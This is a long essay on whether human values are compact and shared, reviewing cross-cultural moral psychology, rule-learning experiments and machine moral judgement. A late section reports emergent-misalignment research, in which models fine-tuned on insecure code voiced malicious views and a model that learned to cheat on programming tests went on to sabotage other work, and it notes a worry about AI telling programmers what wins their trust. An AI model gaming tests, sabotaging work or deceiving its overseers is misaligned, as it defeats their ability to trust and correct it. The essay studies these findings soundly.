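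The program was right about 80% of the time on paragraphs that people had already coded. But the human coders found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" about family would have been right 94% of the time. The actual program found 110 of the 138 but also picked out 469 others, so about four in five of its positive answers were wrong. Its agreement with the human coders ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

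These errors add up when we estimate how many societies hold each value. In the original 60 societies, the program found fairness in 58%, while people found it in 15%. In the 196 new societies, the program found it in 43%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by about the same amount in both groups, so the true figures are probably similar too. This is a reasonable guess, but someone would have to check it by coding a sample of the new societies by hand. The new societies also provide less evidence than 196 unrelated societies would, because neighbouring peoples often inherit the same norms or borrow them from each other. The archive's editors selected the original 60 partly to reduce this problem.

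Counting words has a more basic limitation. If a paragraph contains the word "clan", the ethnographer was writing about families, but the people described may not have thought helping family was good. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues have since built a new dictionary from the judgements of many ordinary readers, which may make the method more accurate.

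The most informative parts of the machine study are the passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid, but another wrote that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate, and recalled a Navajo man who thanked him with the words "you can do it again some day".

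Alfano and colleagues think such cases show the seven values competing, not a society rejecting one of them. This explanation fits the cattle raids, which display courage and target enemies. It fits less well for the !Kung of southern Africa, who, according to one ethnographer, attach no value to fighting and whose heroes are healers. They seem not to admire martial courage at all, rather than to admire it less than some rival value, although they may admire other ways of being brave.

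The list of seven may also be too short. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, where Curry and his collaborators work, lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty among the values that the theory hasn't yet explained. If these turn out to be as widespread as the original seven, people share more values than the survey found, but the shared core is less compact.

### Whose answers count

Ethnographers usually describe a society's rules as a whole, which can hide disagreement among its members. Experiments and questionnaires avoid this by asking individuals, but for a long time psychologists mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, whom critics call WEIRD. Many of these participants were university students.

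A study that covers many countries can still sample a narrow group of people. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* uses answers from 41 cultures, including Nigeria, Peru and Pakistan. But the researchers recruited all 6,665 participants through universities, and their average age was under 22. Students in Nigeria and Peru may have more in common with each other than with farmers in their own countries.

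ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers when it comes to core elements* argues that anyone who claims a feature of moral judgement is universal must test it in small-scale societies, where people live by traditional means such as hunting, herding or gardening. Large societies have exchanged moral and legal ideas for centuries, so agreement between them may be recent. People in small-scale societies also live in conditions closer to those in which a universal moral sense would have evolved.

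### Dividing money

In a 2005 study, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In industrial societies, people typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below 20%.

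Offers varied much more in the small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the money on average and almost never rejected a low offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. People tended to offer more in societies where they bought and sold more in markets and depended more on cooperating with people outside their families.

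People in all of these societies behaved as if they cared about more than money. But the size of an offer is a poor measure of how much someone values fairness. A selfish person will make a high offer if they expect others to reject low ones, and a generous person may offer little where nobody minds. Offers therefore depend on both what people value and what they expect of each other, and the Machiguenga might behave differently if their neighbours did.

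People in the same culture can also disagree about what fairness requires. In their comment on Curry and colleagues, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Each player thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The one who had done more work favored dividing the earnings in proportion to work, and the other favored dividing them equally.

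### Accidents and intentions

Western law and morality treat a deliberate injury as much worse than an accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, asked whether people everywhere make this distinction. They told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. In the stories, someone struck another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the person acted by accident or had a reason to avoid the act. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how others would think of the person.

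Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. The effect also varied by society and was largest in the two Western samples, so a study of Los Angeles alone would have overestimated how much intentions matter to people in general. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia, though with only about 32 people per society they could easily have missed a small one.

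In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the answers are comparable. The Yasawans rated every act about the same, near the middle of the scale, and he suspects they thought it proper to answer all the questions in the same way. The theft in the story was also between strangers, while Yasawans know nearly everyone around them. Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, though it might also come from real differences of moral opinion. If he is right, the study shows that people's answers differ, but not how much their moral judgements differ.

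Detailed fieldwork can help separate the two. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They understand the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongs, and they apply it to other offences and even to incest when they ask who is to blame. Intentions can still seem irrelevant to them at first, because they expect disaster to follow incest even if the couple didn't know they were related, think innocent people may suffer for it, and hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. Astuti and Bloch conclude that they are considering two questions at once, one about blame and a more disturbing one about what incest would do to society.

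This suggests that some of the variation is in which question people consider the important one. Western law also sometimes ignores intentions, as when a shop has to pay for an injury it took every care to prevent. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, people everywhere judge one another in some contexts only by their actions and the results. Everyone in these studies seems to have the idea that intentions matter, but societies differ in where they apply it.

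### Trolleys and cars

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one person. The percentages are the shares of people who chose to intervene, averaged across countries.

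- **Switch (81%).** Someone can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker. The death is a side effect.
- **Loop (72%).** Someone can divert the trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five, but the body of one worker will stop it.
- **Footbridge (51%).** Someone can push a large man in front of the trolley, and his body will stop it.

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to intervene in Switch and least willing in Footbridge. Other researchers have found similar agreement. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared 659 people from Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada. Both Russian and Western participants thought it worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act, worse to use harm as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse to harm someone through physical contact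 than without it. In 2022, Bence Bago and his colleagues reported a study of 45 countries. People in all of the study's cultural groups judged a sacrifice more harshly if it required physical force, but outside the West it was unclear whether this effect also depended on intention.

These verdicts concern very specific cases, so they count against the idea that cultures agree only on vague generalities. But the share of people who would intervene varied a good deal between countries in the study by Awad and colleagues. People in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia, and Americans were among the most willing in the West, so the usual comparisons between these countries exaggerate the difference between East and West.

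Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.64 in the Footbridge dilemma. Earlier experiments found that people distrust those who approve of such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy, and may eventually find it unthinkable. If this is correct, people who reflected without fear of losing friends might agree more than they do now.

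The explanation is still tentative, because the pattern comes mostly from a handful of Asian countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among people who live by gardening in Nicaragua. The theory seems to predict low acceptance in small communities, where everyone knows everyone else and friends must be hard to replace.

The trolley answers came from visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to survey people about what self-driving cars should do in an emergency. In 2018, Awad and his colleagues analysed almost 40 million decisions about whom such a car should spare. Around the world, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern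 cluster, which included Japan and China, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America.

Neither dataset represents whole populations, because people found the website themselves. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of those who answered the trolley questions were young, college-educated men. The car scenarios also forced people to choose, so someone who thought age should make no difference could only express this by sparing the young about half the time. The clusters may therefore overstate how much people in different countries want age to matter.

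### What questionnaires add

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has spent decades asking people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. He groups the values into ten types and arranges them in a circle. Types that tend to go together, such as conformity and security, are next to each other, and types that tend to conflict, such as concern for everyone's welfare and the desire for power, are on opposite sides. He found much the same circle in most of the countries he studied.

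More surprisingly, people in different countries tend to rank the ten types in a similar order. In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that in most of the more than 50 nations they studied, people put benevolence, independent thought and concern for everyone's welfare near the top, and power, tradition and excitement near the bottom. Societies may rank family and group differently, as Curry and colleagues suspected, but Schwartz's results suggest that some rankings vary less.

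This evidence has two limits. National averages hide large differences between people within each country, and a general ranking of values settles few real choices. Two people may both say that benevolence matters more than security, but one might take in a refugee whom the other would turn away, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

People also agree to some extent about which wrongs are worst. Curry and colleagues list an earlier comparison of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, in which people generally agreed on the relative seriousness of various antisocial offences and on how much punishment they deserved. Such offences are probably an easy case for agreement, since most communities have good reason to suppress them.

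Questionnaires about moral foundations show more variation. Mohammad Atari and his colleagues published a revised questionnaire in 2023 that replaced fairness with two separate values, equality and proportionality (giving people what they have earned). According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), purity varied most between cultures, and people in less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies endorsed it more. Women scored higher than men on equality, and men scored higher on proportionality. Some people who say they value fairness therefore seem to value different things.

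Comparing scores between countries is risky, though, because the same question may not measure the same value everywhere. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* reports a test of the original five foundations in 30 societies. The results supported the division into five, but how strongly each question was linked to its foundation differed between Western and other samples. A question about chastity, for example, might be a better measure of concern for purity in some societies than in others. If so, a gap between two countries' scores may partly reflect the wording of the questions.

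### Weight, scope and application

Cultures can agree about particular cases as well as abstract values. People in 42 countries ranked the acceptability of three very specific killings in the same order. Some of the agreement on abstract values, however, comes from categories broad enough to include both revenge and forgiveness. Societies mostly agree on which considerations count and whether each counts for or against an act. They differ more in how much each consideration counts, whom it protects and what falls under it.

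Differences in whom a value protects are easy to miss, because people often state a rule without saying whom it covers. For example, two villages can accept the same rule against theft while each admires its own young men for robbing the other. Curry and colleagues' coding rules for property described the norm as not stealing "from your group at least". Sperber points out that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in their own village. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved of it. This tendency may be widespread, but it produces disagreement, because the same act is close to home for some people and far away for others.

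This evidence counts against Prinz's claim that examples of moral universals are difficult to find. It fits much better with Wong's more limited relativism, on which moralities share some norms but rank their values differently. In his comment on Curry and colleagues, Wong suggests that pluralism may be more viable than either extreme relativism or strict universalism. The evidence also fits the view that evolution gave humans a common core, as long as that core resembles Ross's list of duties more than a formula for weighing them.

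Whether people with such a core would converge depends partly on whether they recognise one another's reasons. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil largely agreed on which moral arguments apply to which opinions on a range of public questions. This is encouraging, because people who disagree about a law can still discuss it if they see the same considerations as relevant. But the study covers only four countries, and people can agree that an argument applies without agreeing on how strong it is.

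Someone who thinks that a few principles suffice, as Sidgwick did, can still claim that much of the remaining variation comes from different circumstances and beliefs. Most of these studies can't test that claim, because they recorded people's moral judgments but not the factual beliefs behind them. The people Astuti and Bloch studied in Madagascar believed that incest brings catastrophe on the innocent, and anyone who believed that might well think the whole community should help repair the damage. If people there gave up that belief, they might come to judge accidental incest much as people in Los Angeles do, or it might still horrify them.

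## Whether values can be learned from examples and extended to new cases

A child in Madagascar or Los Angeles hears adults judge a limited number of acts, and then judges acts that nobody has discussed with her. If she mostly judges them as the adults would, she must have found a pattern in the examples or been born with one. This bears on whether values are compact, because nobody could extend verdicts that had no pattern.

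The pattern needn't be simple, though. Suppose an act can have or lack each of 30 morally relevant features, such as breaking a promise or saving a life, which makes about a billion possible combinations. If each feature always counts for or against an act by a fixed amount, a learner needs only 30 numbers to judge every combination. If any two features can also strengthen or cancel each other, she needs another 435 numbers, one for each pair. If there is no pattern, she needs a verdict for each of the billion combinations. A child might well learn 465 numbers from a few thousand examples, but they would not be a few principles that she could state and apply.

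### Patterns and particularists

The best-known argument from learning is aimed at particularists such as Dancy. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) begin by noting that our verdict on an act can change as we learn more about it. We may think someone acted wrongly in breaking a promise, change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. They argue that since people learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of such cases and then apply them to new ones, the cases must have something in common that a learner can detect. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, the examples would not help a learner judge the next case.

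Some particularists seem to deny that there is any such common feature. They hold that morality is "shapeless". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines shapelessness as the thesis that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have no natural commonality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "kind" doesn't include a description of what kind acts have in common, but someone who knew which acts were kind might still discover a common feature. On the strong version, there is no common feature to discover. The argument from learning is a serious problem only for the strong version.

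Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replies that learners do need similarities between cases, but that these can be similarities that people who reject principles also accept. People recognise a friend's face from an angle they have never seen, though few could say what all the views have in common. Dancy has also suggested that artificial neural networks, which learn to classify examples without being given a rule, help show how people could do the same in ethics.

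The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up this suggestion and trained simple networks to classify moral cases. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he uses them to raise doubts about Dancy's view. He argues that people judge how similar cases are by comparing them along several dimensions, and that short general standards ("killing counts against an act") are attempts to describe those dimensions. So a learner given no principles may still sort cases in a way that principles partly describe.

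McKeever and Ridge make the stronger claim that a person could judge reliably in every new situation only if a finite number of features can be reasons, and a finite number of others can strengthen or cancel them, in regular ways. But perhaps nobody is that reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of their critics regard moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can still fail in utterly novel ones. If so, the existence of wise people shows that familiar cases have a pattern, but not whether it extends to utterly novel ones.

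### An innate moral grammar

According to the encyclopedia, people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn those rules from what they hear, because they get little instruction and much of the speech around them is incomplete or wrong. He concluded that they are born with a language faculty. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, set out the corresponding view of morality, in which people unconsciously apply principles they may be unable to state.

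The legal scholar John Mikhail has developed this view in most detail, first in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke, and later in *Universal moral grammar*. His main evidence is that people judge the Switch and Footbridge versions of the trolley problem differently. On Mikhail's account, a person hearing the story works out what happened in what order, what caused what, and which results were goals, means or side effects. She then applies a few rules, including one against deliberate battery (unwanted physical contact) and one that permits some harms only as side effects.

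Mikhail argues that children couldn't learn from instruction to sort the results of an act into means and side effects, since nobody teaches them to. Adults often can't state the distinction. When Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked people in 2006 to explain their moral judgments, most could say that harming someone is worse than letting harm happen, but only about a third could say that it is worse to use harm as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

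A moral grammar of this kind would be a compact core for the part of ethics about when people may cause harm. It would not explain why friendship or knowledge is worth having. It also would not guarantee convergence, because Chomsky's universal grammar is compatible with thousands of languages. In his view, speakers of English and Japanese share an innate faculty, but no amount of reflection would lead them to the same word order.

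### Inferring a rule from its violations

In *Learning Moral Rules*, Lopez (2018) argues that children could learn these distinctions from evidence after all. She relies on an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds took a new word to mean "dog" when the experimenter applied it to one Dalmatian, but "Dalmatian" when the experimenter applied it to three. Both meanings fit all three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three dogs were Dalmatians.

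Bayes' rule explains this if the children expect the examples to be typical. Suppose one dog in ten is a Dalmatian, and a child begins with odds of 20 to 1 that a new word means "dog" rather than "Dalmatian". A single Dalmatian example is ten times as probable if the word means "Dalmatian" as if it means "dog", so it reduces her odds to 2 to 1. Three Dalmatians are a thousand times as probable, so the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian". Psychologists call this the size principle, because each example that fits both hypotheses raises the odds of the narrower one.

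Nichols, Kumar and colleagues applied the principle to moral rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They showed adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked whether new acts would break it too. Some participants saw only people who had brought about a certain result. Others also saw people who had found the result already there and left it. The first group tended to infer that the rule prohibited causing the result, and the second that it also prohibited letting the result continue. A child could learn the difference between doing and allowing in the same way. Lopez imagines one whose parents scold him much more for taking another child's biscuit than for failing to share his own.

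The size principle can't be the whole explanation, however. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred from a single example of someone deliberately causing a result that the rule covered only acts. If half the violations of a broader rule, which also forbids allowing the result, would be cases of allowing, one example favours the narrower rule by a factor of only two. The participants must have expected the narrower rule beforehand.

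Someone who believes in a moral grammar can say that people innately expect a new rule to prohibit only acts. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from the rules they already know, most of which are of that kind. They borrow an idea from Nelson Goodman. If you have opened several bags of marbles and each held marbles of a single colour, one white marble from a new bag will convince you that the rest are white. Goodman called what you have learned about bags in general an overhypothesis. In support of their view, Ayars and Nichols found that people who had just learned rules against allowing a result were more likely to expect the next rule to prohibit allowing a result too.

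Learners also draw conclusions about acts that no rule mentions. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus told American adults about an imaginary set of rules for mice. People tended to infer that mice could do anything else when the only two rules were prohibitions, and that everything else was forbidden when the only two rules were permissions. In *Rational rules*, Nichols uses such reasoning to explain how people come to believe in a principle of liberty.

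Other experiments have tested how people decide who a rule applies to. Adults and children aged five to eight saw members of invented groups break an invented rule. If every example comes from one group, a Bayesian learner should begin to suspect that the rule is only for that group. The adults and older children did so, but the younger children mostly kept applying the rule to everyone. People of all ages were more inclined to extend it to other groups than a simple Bayesian model predicted.

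These results make an innate grammar less necessary as an explanation, but they don't rule one out. Most of the participants were adults, who had already learned many rules. And even if people can learn a distinction from suitable evidence, they may not have learned it that way. To settle the matter, we would need to know what evidence children get. Researchers could record how often parents scold children for causing harm and how often for allowing it, then check whether children draw the distinction earlier when the gap between the two is larger.

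If Nichols and Lopez are right, children learn morality by the same compact method they use to learn facts, but they learn whatever rules their community teaches. Lopez thinks this would make moral judgement easier to improve. One reader of her post objected that it would also make serious errors harder to escape. A girl in ancient Israel might learn correctly that the law required people to stone an adulteress. If her whole moral sense came from her community's rules, the reader argued, she could not discover that the punishment was unjust. This goes too far, since she might notice that it conflicted with another rule she had learned, perhaps one about mercy. Still, children in communities with different rules would learn from different evidence, so good reasoning alone would not lead them to the same values.

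### Inferring one value from another

People can also predict values for which they have no examples. You have probably never seen how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but you can be fairly sure that he doesn't want one in his bedroom. You infer that he wants to stay healthy and that a scorpion would threaten his health. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this example to argue that human values have a generative structure.

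His proposal can be put as a formula:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to everything else the person values

Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 4% if she is vaccinated and 10% if she isn't. Vaccination reduces her expected loss from 10 to 4, so it is worth 6 to her. If she dislikes needles and gives the injection a value of −1, the total is 5. If she also thinks she is already immune, the total is −1. Someone who sees Miriam get vaccinated can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

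An ordinary utility function leaves this structure out. It records that Miriam values being vaccinated and being well, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps keep her well. De Font-Reaulx thinks this omission makes human values look less predictable than they are. A music service can guess which songs you will like from the choices of similar listeners, but that method fails for a catastrophe that has never happened. We can still predict that people would want to prevent one, because it would destroy so much else that they value.

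de Font-Reaulx concludes that values are not irreducibly complex. His argument does show that a long list of wants can come from a shorter one, and it gives a good reason to think that a learner could avoid many disasters without having seen examples of them. But Yudkowsky's thesis is about what people value for its own sake, and the formula takes those intrinsic values as given. Nothing in it would shorten Frankena's list unless some entries turned out to be means to others. De Font-Reaulx also cites evidence that the brain compares options in a common currency of subjective value. A common currency makes it possible to compare a burger with free speech, but it no more explains why people value either than a price list explains why people buy things.

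The inference is also less reliable if means turn into ends. In Rigoli's story, Alexander kept pursuing conquest after it stopped bringing him what he first wanted. Someone who knew only his basic values and his beliefs would predict that he would stop.

### Machines that predict moral verdicts

In comparing values to independent gears, Yudkowsky also predicted that a machine's factual reasoning would carry over to unfamiliar problems but its moral training might not. One reason is that a feature that matters may be the same in every training example. If every happy person in the examples is conscious, the machine can't learn from them that happiness requires consciousness. He added that if an AI seemed to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, we should suspect that it had learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

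He made this prediction before large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. To test the prediction against these models, we have to distinguish three things a system may do. It may predict what people would say about a case. It may use those predictions to avoid conduct that people would condemn. Or it may contain a short theory from which people's verdicts follow. A successful con artist is very good at predicting what people would condemn but does it anyway, and most decent people predict such judgments and act on them without having a short theory that explains them.

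Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released in 2021, was built only to predict people's moral judgements. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million such judgements by people in the United States. In the first version of their paper, human checkers accepted 92.1% of its answers to new questions, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model without this training. Delphi also handled some unusual combinations, calling it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill a bear to save your child, and wrong to kill a bear to please your child.

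However, most of the test questions came from the same sources as the training examples, so the 92.1% figure is weak evidence of how Delphi handles new kinds of problems. Users soon found problems it got wrong, and when one asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi answered "you should". The final paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that Delphi generalised better than ordinary language models but had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced common biases. Yudkowsky expected failures like the genocide answer, but this one may have come from a shallow rule of approving anything that makes people happy, which would be a defect in this learner and not evidence that the pattern is hard to find.

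Later models have done well on some tests and badly on others. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in six languages. They measured agreement with human verdicts using the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. In English, the models scored 0.93 on a test of everyday moral judgement and 0.72 on one about exceptions to rules. On another test, they compared the models' answers in each language with verdicts from people who spoke it. The scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

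The low scores in Arabic and Hindi don't by themselves confirm that moral learning fails to carry over, because language models usually do worse on factual questions too in languages with less training text. Yudkowsky's prediction was about the difference between moral and factual questions, so testing it would require problems of both kinds that were equally unfamiliar and in the same language.

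Farid and colleagues also traced more than 26,000 responses back to training texts and found that only about 3% of the wording overlapped exactly. So the models weren't simply copying sentences, though they may have been paraphrasing them. In the explanations that one model gave for its answers, appeals to good consequences were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were. This doesn't show that the model contains a short theory, because a second model classified the explanations, and an explanation may have little to do with how a system reached its answer.

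On the whole, language models have extended moral judgement to new cases better than one would expect if each case depended on a separate mechanism. But people have written about almost everything, so few moral problems are as far from the models' training data as general relativity was from our ancestors' search for fruit. The models' success also doesn't refute the complexity thesis. Yudkowsky stated that thesis for a system that must be complete without further data from people, and a model with billions of parameters, trained on a large body of human opinion, is hardly a compact statement of values.

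### Narrow training on bad conduct

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reported that a model trained to behave badly in one respect also behaved badly in others, which would be unexpected if values were independent of one another. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly out of line with human values. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others praised Nazi leaders. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

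This broad effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code. It did not appear when the researchers trained on the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. Researchers at Anthropic found something similar later in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage other work, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

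Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted Betley and colleagues' result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He took it as a sign that good things were becoming entangled in the model as a "central preference vector".

Later work has made this interpretation more plausible. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and got misaligned answers unrelated to that advice up to 40% of the time. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated how those numbers differed on average between misaligned and ordinary answers. When they removed this difference from models trained on other kinds of bad advice, most of the misaligned answers disappeared there too. They later found that it was harder to train a model to give only bad medical advice than to make it bad in general. Researchers at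 OpenAI identified an internal feature that was most active on the words of morally dubious characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour. In January 2026, *Nature* published a version of Betley and colleagues' study that reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

These experiments concern what a model does, so they are better evidence than Delphi about whether its conduct depends on a general distinction between good and bad. It does so only partly, since most of GPT-4o's answers remained normal after the training. The distinction may also come from fiction and history as much as from ethics. In human writing, a character who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably a villain, and villains tend to be bad in many ways. A model that has learned this can move from one kind of villainy to another without any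 principle that connects them.

Even if a model has a single internal switch between good and bad conduct, the switch may be simple only in the way that the word "good" is simple, as a pointer to a great deal of information stored elsewhere in the network. To find out whether that information is compact, researchers would have to study cases where two good things conflict and nobody is acting badly. Someone who can tell a saboteur from an honest programmer may still not know how large a benefit would justify breaking a promise, and people who agree entirely about saboteurs disagree about that.

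## Whether moral disagreement survives information and argument

People who agree that sabotage is wrong may still disagree about whether a country should execute murderers. Suppose Helen supports the death penalty because she believes it prevents murders, and Victor opposes it because he believes it doesn't. If they learned whether it does, they might agree. But suppose Helen would support it even if it prevented no murders, because she thinks murderers deserve to die, and Victor would oppose it however many lives it saved. Their disagreement is probably *fundamental*, meaning that it would remain even if they agreed on all the non-moral facts and made no errors of reasoning.

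Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, adds that both parties must be willing to change their minds in light of new evidence. He points out that a single fundamental disagreement, say, over whether to give away 20% or 30% of one's salary, would matter very little. People's values would fail to converge only if such disagreements were common or concerned important questions.

### Why it is hard to observe

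Nobody knows all the relevant facts or reasons perfectly, so nobody has observed whether two people who did would still disagree. We have to guess from real arguments. If two people still disagree after ten years of argument, their disagreement may be fundamental, or there may be some fact that neither has thought of. Someone who expects convergence can always suggest a missing fact, but if they do so in every case, no evidence could count against their view.

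It is also hard to say how well informed and rational the parties must be. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, notes that if the standard is close to omniscience, it no longer applies to human beings. If it is much lower, people could obviously meet it and still disagree.

In 2008, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed taking an actual moral disagreement and looking for an explanation that would make it superficial. The parties may have different factual beliefs or something to gain, or one of them may be reasoning badly. They may also be applying the same principle in different circumstances. For example, people who think killing is permissible only in extreme conditions might accept infanticide during a famine and condemn it in a rich country. If none of these explanations fits, the disagreement is more likely to be fundamental.

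### Birds on strings

The American philosopher Richard Brandt had already tried something similar. He thought a moral judgement was justified for everyone only if all people would share the underlying attitude when they were impartial, vividly aware of the facts and in a normal state of mind. He couldn't find out whether they would from anthropologists' reports, which seldom explained which moral differences came from religious or other factual beliefs. So he went to the American Southwest to study the Hopi himself, and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

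Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but the Hopi did not think animals were incapable of pain, or that an afterlife would make up for their suffering. If anything, they thought animals were closer to humans than most white Americans did. He cautiously concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude.

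Brandt's study is better evidence than most ethnography because he asked about the beliefs behind the attitude. But his own standard required people to be vividly aware of the facts, and someone can know that a bird feels pain without having thought much about what that is like for the bird. Many Americans who would be shocked by the children's game also eat chickens that have lived in worse conditions, so it isn't clear what their own attitude would be if they thought vividly about animals. Brandt showed that the two groups differed although neither denied that the birds suffered, but he couldn't show that they would still differ after each had thought as hard about the birds as he had.

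### Honour in the American South

Doris and Plakias's best-known example comes from *Culture of Honor* (1996), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. In a culture of honour, a man who lets an insult pass shows that others can bully him, so he must make the person who insulted him take it back, or punish that person. Nisbett and Cohen think such cultures tend to develop among herders in remote places, since animals are easy to steal and there may be no police to call. Herders from Britain settled much of the American South, and on this account their descendants kept the code after they gave up herding. White southern men are much more likely than other white American men to be involved in killings that start with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in killings during a robbery.

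The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes two of their experiments. In the first, hundreds of employers received a letter from an invented 27-year-old job applicant who admitted to a conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups treated the thief alike. One southerner wrote that anyone could have ended up in the killer's situation and invited him to drop in.

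In the second experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples, supposedly to measure their blood sugar. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of them in a narrow corridor and called them an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about twice as much in southerners who were insulted as in southerners who weren't, and testosterone rose three times as much. The insult had little effect on either hormone in northerners.

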